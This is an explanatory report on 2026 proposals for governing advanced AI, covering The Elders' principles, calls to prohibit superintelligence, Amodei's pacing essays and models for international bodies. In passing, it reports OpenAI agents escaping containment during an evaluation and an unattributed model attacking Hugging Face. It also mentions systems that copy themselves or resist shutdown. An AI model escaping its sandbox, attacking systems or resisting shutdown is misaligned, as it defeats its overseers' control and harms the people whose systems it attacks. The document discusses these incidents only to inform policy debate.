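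By July, The Elders' publications treated the AI race as real. The group published a declaration from Rome on AI and nuclear weapons, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reproduced as *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). The declaration takes its theme from Pope Leo XIV and warns of "an equally dangerous AI race" during a worsening nuclear one. Its first principle is headed "Disarming the Next Arms Race".

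### The principles of September 2026

The Elders published their *AI Principles for Leaders* on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. In the preamble, they accuse the world's governments of failing to protect their peoples from "existential and other threats". They then make their clearest request to particular countries, saying the United States and China "must take the lead" in starting to negotiate common safety standards.

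Under the principle titled *Humanity*, The Elders write that AI must serve human beings, without threatening their rights or existence, and "must never control humans". That last phrase could refer to people losing control of a very capable system, or to existing software that sets a delivery driver's route and pay. Ordinary labour law can deal with the second problem but not the first.

*Safety* repeats the March declaration's statement that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, and adds that leaders cannot leave this to the companies. *Cooperation* starts from the premise that no country can manage the risks alone. The Elders think international agreements can encourage responsible development while leaving room for innovation and commercial competition.

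Under *Trust*, The Elders say leaders should tell people what AI can and cannot do, what dependencies it may create and who is likely to gain or lose. But governments can share only what they know, and British and American testers can't see unreleased models unless the companies agree. The Elders partly allow for this by asking leaders to be open about what nobody, including AI developers, yet knows.

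*Accountability* means enforcing existing law, writing the law that is missing and "breaking concentrated power where it has grown excessive". The last is a job for competition authorities, which could act now without a new treaty. The Elders also assert that setting rules does not mean falling behind. That depends on what rivals do, and the Elders offer no evidence about it.

Under the most pointed principle, *Independence*, a leader cannot govern an industry while relying on it for advice, infrastructure, campaign support or promises of jobs, and no government should hand core functions to systems that neither the public nor the state can examine. Anyone can check for such dependence in public records of a government's contracts, donations and appointments. Few governments that buy AI services from American companies would meet this standard.

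*Restraint* concerns war. The Elders want leaders to reject weapons that select their own targets and commercial AI systems that influence who becomes a target. The General Assembly kept military AI out of the UN Panel's remit, so the UN's own experts may not assess it. *Solidarity* means that leaders should give everyone affected by AI a part in decisions about it, instead of leaving them only to consume it or suffer from it.

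A single government could follow most of these principles on its own. The exception is *Cooperation*, for which the text mentions no inspectors, deadline or forum for talks. The group's standing programme, according to The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, is to press governments to "work towards a global norm-setting body". Such a body would write rules, whereas the IAEA, the model in 2023, also sends inspectors. The Elders may just be leaving the details to negotiators, since their preamble cites the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, which both have inspectors. The sitting leaders who issued a call on the same day were more specific. They wanted to study a specialised institution that could help with verification, according to El Comercio's *Líderes de 22 países piden que la IA sea supervisada por humanos* (2026).

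The choice of who should begin has also changed. In 2023 any group of countries could have started the process, with the risk that the two most important ones would stay away. In 2026 those two have to start it, so either can stop it by doing nothing. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that, the day after the principles came out, President Trump used his speech to the General Assembly to denounce any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. A world agency would almost certainly count as such a scheme, though common standards negotiated between two governments might not.

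### "Not to slow progress"

The Elders state that the goal of international cooperation "is not to slow progress" but to make AI safe, trustworthy and beneficial for everyone. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, their partner in 2024, published a call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. More than 106,000 people have signed it. Dario Amodei also asked companies in September to go more slowly, though his call to pace frontier development is milder than a ban.

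The Elders' sentence is easy to defend if it is about purpose. Any safety standard that a model can fail will sometimes delay a release, but the delay is a side effect, as it is when a crash test delays a car. Read more strictly, the sentence rules out agreements meant to hold capabilities back until safeguards catch up. That is a serious omission, because a race between developers is dangerous precisely when capabilities run ahead of safeguards. Common tests would show both sides how dangerous their newest models were without giving either a reason to wait.

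The wording makes diplomatic sense because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to open talks that they expect to slow their growth, and many poorer countries want more AI. British voters might accept a slower pace, though. In a YouGov poll that The National reported in September, 61% of Britons supported slowing AI development. Four in five also doubted that governments could regulate it effectively, which is awkward for a group whose main message is that governments should take charge.

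Robinson, one of the Elders, has since gone much further than the September principles. In November, during the UN climate conference in Turkey, she told Irish radio that AI had "gone far enough" and that she did not support the idea of superintelligence. "We should stop all this, quite frankly. Pause it definitely," she said, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*. "All this" could mean superintelligence, the swarms of agents she had just described, or the whole industry. She also thought it would be "useful" if the "AI bubble" burst, because governments could then rethink and put proper structures in place. She therefore sees a slowdown as a way to gain time for governance, whereas the principles promise governance without a slowdown.

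The Journal reports that Amodei had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10% or more, and Robinson asked who would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works well against a company that chooses to build AI, but less well for governments, because a country that doesn't build it is still exposed to the risk from those that do. That supports an international agreement more than a pause in one country. Robinson was speaking for herself, so the group's position hasn't changed, but officials can now cite either her view or the group's, whichever suits them, on whether former leaders favour a pause.

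### Other former leaders

Four days before the principles appeared, Robinson made a more conventional case in TIME with Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

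Üzümcü's former organisation inspects commercial chemical plants, so its work is a closer precedent for inspecting AI companies than checks on state reactors are. Under him, it oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons that Syria had declared. Syria had not declared everything, and UN-backed investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. This history supports the claim that rivals can agree to inspections, but it also shows that inspectors are much better at checking what a state declares than at finding what it hides. The chemical weapons treaty also took more than a decade to negotiate, which would be too slow if dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years.

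Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, has a different priority. His institute's September 2026 report, *Leading in the Age of AI*, is mainly about how governments should use AI. Keegan McBride, who wrote the report, said leaders "cannot sit out the age of AI". The National describes the report's central proposal as an AI-based intelligence and simulation service at the centre of government, which would spot threats and test the effects of a policy before ministers commit to it. Departments would share data through secure systems, and an institutional memory would preserve past decisions and their lessons. Politicians would still make the decisions.

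Blair agrees that governments must deal with the dangers, but he warns that countries which fail to absorb a technological revolution suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage". He has a point that a government with no experience of AI will regulate it badly. But his plan could conflict with the Elders' principle of *Independence*. If ministers test their policies on a foreign company's model, and nobody in the state can examine how it reaches its results, the company has some influence over those policies, including its own regulation. Leaving the decisions to humans does not remove the problem if the model generates their options. To adopt AI and stay independent, a state would have to use systems it can inspect, which would usually mean giving up some capability.

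On 21 September about 100 former heads of state and government also issued a joint call for countries to renew international cooperation. The call came from an initiative of the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy. Gordon Brown, another former British prime minister and a trustee of the foundation, spoke for it. A press release, carried by Adnkronos as *Around 100 Former Heads of State and Government Call on Current Leaders* (2026), mentions AI once, in a list with conflict, climate change, pandemics, inequality and migration. The foundation's poll found that 57% of people in 34 countries want their country to cooperate on global challenges even if it has to compromise on some national interests. The question was about cooperation in general, so the result is weak evidence about support for AI inspectors.

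### What they can lend, and who would pay

Unlike sitting leaders, former leaders do not need campaign money, so they can attack an industry's influence over politicians without risking an election. Some have also run the kind of body they are asking for. In 2003, when Brundtland headed the World Health Organization, it advised travellers to stay away from Beijing and Toronto because of SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease, and the Canadian government protested. The organisation could not punish either country, but its warnings kept visitors away. An AI body that could only publish its findings might put similar pressure on companies that need customers and investors.

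Santos, who negotiated Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, writes in *My message from South Africa* that half of all peace agreements fail within five years because the parties do not carry them out. He adds that communities in Colombia are still waiting for everything their agreement promised. He was writing about wars, but carrying out any agreement takes money, staff and political will over many years, which retired leaders cannot supply. They have no vote at the UN and no budget to commit. None of the Elders who signed the AI statements has governed the United States or China, the two countries the group wants to act first, so it has to persuade their governments from outside.

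The Elders have said little about money. They proposed their agency in 2023 without a budget. The IAEA relies largely on assessed contributions, and an agency modelled on it presumably would too, but they did not specify this. They also did not say who would pay in their two statements of 2024 or in the declaration with Bengio, even though Robinson complained in June 2024 that governments and international organisations lacked the capacity and expertise to keep up. Under the *Trust* principle, leaders are supposed to explain how AI's gains and losses are likely to be distributed, but the principle does not cover who should compensate the losers. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, supports The Elders' AI work.

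## What have AI researchers and civil society called for?

The Elders say their principles would govern AI without slowing it down, but AI researchers and campaigners have argued mostly about whether to slow it. They issued several appeals between October 2025 and November 2026. Some signatories want governments to forbid superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Others, including many people who build frontier models, want development to go more slowly, or want governments at least to be able to slow it.

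### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would lift it only if scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

More than 800 people had signed at launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and now exceeds 106,000. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the early signatories. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, counted five Nobel laureates and called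 the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. So support isn't limited to one party or profession. The large totals are weaker evidence of support, because signing a web page is easy and commits nobody to a particular law.

The sentence names no legislature or agency and gives no test for either condition. For example, it is unclear whether a survey in which 70% of AI researchers expected superintelligence to be safe would count as consensus, or whether "buy-in" would be measured by opinion polls or a referendum. The institute said it wanted to make widely known how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short text that both Bannon and Hinton could sign served that aim better than a draft treaty would have.

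In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interpreted the demand narrowly, as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. He wrote this when the statement had 32,214 signatures, well before AI companies began reporting that their models do a growing share of the work on the next models.

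The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 includes the same prohibition, with both conditions, as part of a longer programme. Its supporters also want off-switches on powerful systems, legal liability for developers, and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist being shut down. A government could adopt those measures without first defining superintelligence.

On 23 September 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). OpenAI had also called the July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". In 2024, Miotti and his colleagues had proposed a fuller plan, in which countries would block superintelligence for 20 years and build international institutions to keep rivalry from undermining the ban.

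### Appeals from July 2026

Economists published an appeal titled *We Must Act Now* on 13 July 2026. The same week, more than 200 people met for three days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. Dumont (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* that the participants included former Italian prime minister Romano Prodi, Nobel peace laureates Muhammad Yunus and Maria Ressa, and several nuclear experts.

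Most of them wanted safeguards in place before abuses became impossible to control. The clearest request came from Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist and president of the Pugwash Conferences, a long-running series of scientists' meetings on disarmament. She wants governments to apply the precautionary principle, acting against a grave danger before there is proof of it, and she fears algorithms that interpret satellite images or military situations for those who command nuclear weapons. Her request is much smaller than a ban on superintelligence and probably easier to grant. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

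The letter that drew the most attention was *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324.

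Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed, according to Fortune (2026). The request is modest. The signatories want ways to slow or stop automated research to be in place, but they leave open when anyone should use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they are not calling for a stop or a pause.

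The open letter from frontier lab employees was general enough for people to sign even if they disagreed about how soon a slowdown is needed. OpenAI endorsed it with a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and also signed, wrote "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later made more specific requests. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants national AI institutes to build the technical means for this together.

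### Containment standards and an incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. Containment means keeping an AI system, especially one being tested, from reaching computers it is not supposed to reach.

Both requests address what went wrong in July. The OpenAI agents escaped during an evaluation, before there was a product for a regulator to approve, and a containment standard would apply at that stage. A registry would help identify the model responsible for an attack. At first, nobody knew whose model had attacked Hugging Face. If developers had to report unexplained escapes in one place, someone could match a victim's report with a developer's. The registry would work only if developers reported promptly and honestly, including incidents that nobody outside had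 noticed.

The request had far fewer signatories than the employees' letter, but they came from many more countries, most of which have no frontier developer. It suits these countries because they can use a registry to learn what has escaped and how, even if they cannot slow the AI race.

### Dario Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a programme for "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and argued that the July attack and *recursive self-improvement* had made this urgent. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next.

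He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first asked for one. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that spending another year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

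The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Aditya Sinha's column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

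The middle step faces a legal obstacle because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A joint promise to improve models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) warned of this in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause. Amodei accepts that the companies would need government help and, according to Sinha, wants a waiver.

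After earlier focusing on cooperation, Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced one, and meet safety thresholds before going further.

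Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. It will wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

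Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, an assumption he calls optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, about the lower half of Amodei's "extra year or two". These are upper limits, because a company can keep using the previous model for research while the new one waits. By this rough estimate, Anthropic's voluntary rule is a trial of the method and would provide far less time than Amodei says is needed. In his subtitle, Häggström calls the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it", and Amodei calls it "a first small step".

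### How the demands compare

| Appeal | International body? | Pause, prohibition or neither | Binding or voluntary | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 (the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the same demand) | None named | Prohibition until both conditions hold | Binding | Not in the demand |
| Miotti and ControlAI, September 2026 | Yes, in the 2024 plan | Prohibition | Binding | Not in the demand |
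| Speakers at the Nobel assembly, July 2026 | None agreed | Neither; safeguards, above all for nuclear weapons | Appeals to governments | No sum |
| Employees' *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | A joint effort, not a body | Neither; the means to slow down later | Voluntary | "Support" from Washington, no sum |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Yes, for standards and a registry | Neither | Depends on the body's powers | Not one of the two requests |
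| Amodei, September 2026 | No, agreements between governments | Slower development | First step voluntary, the others need governments | No fund |
| Amodei, November 2026 | No, national law | Slower development, with power to block a model | Binding, with voluntary steps first | No fund |

The scientists' request for a permanent international body is close to what The Elders proposed in 2023. Most of the others want either a rule or the capacity to make one. The employees come closest to asking for public money, since such tools cost money to develop, but they name no amount. In June, Anthropic published economic proposals that included wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would help people who lose work but would not pay for inspectors.

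### Slowing down or stopping

A prohibition can take effect later than pacing, even though it sounds stricter. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a company could keep releasing better models as long as none came close to superintelligence, whereas Amodei's proposed law would delay every frontier developer's next model. The difference shrinks as self-improvement speeds up, because a ban on superintelligence would then have to cover self-improvement, which might produce superintelligence and which Amodei wants to slow.

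The two positions also overlap. If developers must pass a safety threshold before going further and none can, development stops until one can. A prohibition that ends when scientists agree the work is safe is also a threshold. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, treats a pause as one way to pace development. The first option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a compulsory, temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the US government could order one today with little preparation.

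The camps disagree about what should happen while nobody knows whether the next system is safe. Amodei would let a developer proceed once it has taken enough time and passed the available tests. People who want a prohibition would make everyone wait for positive evidence of safety, which they doubt the available tests can supply. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them.

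Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, and objected, "You need to stop the car!" The November essay persuaded him that 85 would have been fairer. The comparison is fair if driving on more slowly doesn't help you see the edge. Amodei thinks it does help, because researchers learn more from each generation of models about how such systems go wrong. His opponents can answer that a model too weak to overpower its makers may behave differently from one that could. No experiment can settle this safely in advance, so much of the dispute depends on how one interprets the evidence from today's models.

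The car comparison also leaves out rival countries. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this is an objection to an American pause without China, and he asks Amodei whether he would accept an indefinite pause that covered everyone. Mowshowitz presumes he would not. Amodei has at least allowed for a full pause, as the most far-reaching of the agreements with China he describes. But his other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply even if every country joined.

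Sinha describes a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. The model has four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Which one occurs depends on the size of the lead, the size of the prize, how bad losing control would be, and the doubt about whether the prize exists. Sinha places Amodei's essay in the last situation. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if its fear of catastrophe grows, but not if its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls still have some use, since a laggard with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, but the criticism that Amodei says too little about persuading China of the danger still holds.

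In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than the *Statement* in September by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist. Some supporters of a ban admit that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and America's lead in AI, and that inspectors might leak sensitive information. Pacing keeps more of the benefits, but companies that set their own pace may always choose one they find acceptable.

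### Companies that ask for rules

Amodei's company, Anthropic, is near the front of the race he wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed technology executives' essays, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial racing is dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

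For the economic argument, Sinha cites George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and has it run for its benefit. If every model above some capability needs a certificate, the companies that already have certificates gain protection from those that don't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same argument about costs, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A leading developer can afford that $200 million a year, but most start-ups could not.

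Amodei answers that the rules should target frontier companies, which would leave small ones alone. That is reasonable for a firm that builds modest products, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders. Some rivals clearly feared this. According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers, though they also had their own interests to protect.

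Some facts count against the idea that Anthropic is capturing its regulator. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, and Sinha remarks that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. In the November essay, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points.

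Anthropic's lobbying is the strongest evidence against him. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but says Anthropic's lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock believes the company wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible.

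Outsiders also cannot easily check the sacrifices that Anthropic reports. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside had seen the original November training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors weeks before Amodei presented a delay as a safety measure. The article accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

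Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but their independence is also disputed. The American Conservative says METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. That is a reason to disclose the connection, but it does not show that METR's findings are wrong. Sinha objects to the arrangement itself. Amodei likens the evaluators to bank supervisors, but the state employs bank supervisors, whereas a developer invites its evaluators and keeps some power to redact. Mowshowitz adds that, to protect their trade secrets, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

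The suspicion of self-interest matters for deciding who should write the rules and who should pay the evaluators. It has little bearing on the case for prohibition, since a ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, and it can't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Bullock has proposed a simple way to test Anthropic's sincerity, in which somebody drafts the strong federal bill that the essay describes and the company says publicly whether it supports the bill.

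## What kinds of international body have been proposed?

Most of the appeals ask for rules without designing a body to apply them, but researchers have gone into more detail. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted possible institutions by what they would do and compared each with existing bodies. Later authors have added other types. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would cap training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

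The proposed bodies are modeled on institutions in climate science (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC), nuclear energy (the IAEA), chemical weapons (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW), aviation (the International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO), money laundering (the Financial Action Task Force, or FATF) and particle physics (the European laboratory CERN).

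To compare the proposed bodies, suppose a company in a member state trains a model and finds in pre-release tests that it can break into well-defended networks without human help. Governments have already agreed that this ability crosses a cyber threshold. The company wants to start selling access in a month, and two rivals in other countries are about half a year behind.

| Type | Closest model | Source of authority | Who votes | What a violator faces |
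|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | IPCC | Mandate from governments | Member governments, by consensus | Nothing, since members have no duties to break |
| Standards and inspection agency | IAEA, OPCW | Treaty | An elected board of member states | A formal finding, then referral to the UN |
| Certification of countries | ICAO, FATF | Agreement between states, backed by their trade laws | Member states, perhaps with experts and civil society | Loss of markets and chips |
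| Joint laboratory | CERN | Founding convention | Member states | Nothing, unless it breaks a contract with the laboratory |
| Cap on training | Arms control treaties | Treaty | In MIRI's draft, the United States and China | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Emergency forum | World Health Organization (WHO) alerts | A promise to report and meet | Depends on the design | Publicity, or loss of a licence |

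### A scientific panel

The IPCC does no research of its own. Member governments nominate experts, who review published work and write a report. Government delegates and scientists then go through the summary line by line and approve it by consensus. Delegates can change the wording only if it stays consistent with the full report. This is slow, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily dispute it later. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

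Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI along these lines. Bengio now co-chairs the UN Panel, which already does much of what they described.

The main weakness is that such a panel depends on research by others. In 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues worried that government-nominated experts would have no established discipline to protect them from political pressure. They thought smaller, less formal groups might keep up better with the technology. But those groups would have less influence with governments, which find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in approving.

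In the example, the panel would probably learn about the model when the company published its test results. It could then explain what they mean, as the UN Panel did after the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not demand access to the model or delay the sale. The panel would have been most useful earlier, by helping governments agree where the threshold should be.

### A standards and inspection agency

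The IAEA's authority over a country depends on that country's consent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), each state without nuclear weapons makes its own agreement with the IAEA, declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. If inspectors find a problem, they report it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which votes on whether the country has broken its obligations. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions.

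The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention in a similar way, and any member can also request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how well the power deters cheating. The OPCW can recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the UN.

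Ho and colleagues describe an AI version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, that would write safety standards, help national regulators apply them and perhaps check compliance. The checks could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the checks get more intrusive. The 400 scientists who wrote in October 2026 asked for a milder form, with containment standards and an incident registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a more ambitious plan by Haydn Belfield, which has four parts: national rules tied to compute, an agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement on chips modelled on the NPT, and an American-led partnership of allies to build frontier AI.

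An agency of this kind would have trouble keeping its standards current, because international standard-setting is slow and a frontier model may be free to download a year later. It would also need to define which systems it covers. The IAEA deals with a few materials that most people never handle, whereas billions of people already use AI.

With such an agency in place, the company in the example would report its test results to its national regulator, which would pass them to the agency. Its evaluators would repeat the tests and confirm that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the agreed standard, the company would then have to secure the model's weights and show that the public version refuses to carry out attacks. If it sold the model anyway and its government did nothing, the agency's board would vote on whether that government had broken its obligations.

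The last step, referring serious cases to the UN Security Council, is the weakest because the five permanent members have a veto. Two of them are the United States and China, so an agency that copied the IAEA exactly would have the least power over the countries that matter most for advanced AI.

### Certifying countries

Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because a badly maintained aircraft from one country can crash in another. ICAO is a UN agency whose 193 members elect a council of 36 states, which adopts minimum standards for air safety. ICAO audits whether each government supervises its own airlines properly, rather than inspecting every airline. It doesn't ground airlines itself, but other governments can refuse flights from countries with poor supervision.

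The FATF does something similar for money laundering without a treaty. Its roughly 40 members agree on standards by consensus, evaluate countries' laws and enforcement, and publish lists of those that fall short. Banks then treat business with a listed country as risky, which makes it slower and more expensive. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries follow the standards without being full members.

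*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to AI. Its proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries instead of companies or models. States would agree on minimum standards, each national regulator would apply them to companies on its territory, and the IAIO would check whether the regulators were doing so. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

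Sanctions usually fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost. The IAIO plan avoids this by making the trade ban a condition of certification. Suppose a certified country sells $2 billion worth of goods a year to an uncertified neighbour and $50 billion worth to other certified countries. If it drops the ban to please its neighbour, it loses its own certificate and puts the $50 billion at risk. It would therefore have little reason to stop enforcing the ban unless other certified countries stopped too.

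*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few states could begin on their own and let the trade rules draw in the rest. Each company would deal with its own national regulator, which would protect trade secrets better than foreign inspections. The IAIO could monitor companies for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. Its board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier developers. The plan does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

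The trade ban is harder to enforce than a ban on flights. An aircraft arrives at an airport with a known registration, but a customs officer can't see which AI model helped to design a car part or write the software inside it. Cutting off a small economy that lacks a certificate would also cost other countries much less than cutting off the United States, which sells much of the world's software and designs most of its AI chips. The threat therefore works best against countries that are unlikely to build a frontier model anyway, though it could still stop smaller countries from becoming havens for developers who want to escape the rules.

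In the example, the company would deal only with its national regulator, which would have to apply the standard before the sale. If the regulator failed to do so, the IAIO could withdraw the country's certificate, and carmakers and banks that use local AI would lose foreign customers. Those businesses would then have a strong reason to lobby their government, which might achieve more than a foreign complaint could. But audits of a whole regulatory system usually come years apart, so buyers would have the model long before the country faced any penalty. The plan deters governments from prolonged carelessness but does not help much in an emergency.

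### A joint laboratory

European states founded CERN by treaty to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. It does not set rules for outsiders. Member states pay for the machines, and each has one vote in the Council. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little reason to fear that a rival is gaining a secret advantage.

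The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would be a CERN-like institution for AI safety research. It would have its own engineers, a lot of compute, and access to models through agreements with the companies that built them. Researchers would study how to make advanced systems reliable and hard to misuse. The project would publish its safety findings. As an incentive to join, members could share ownership of commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

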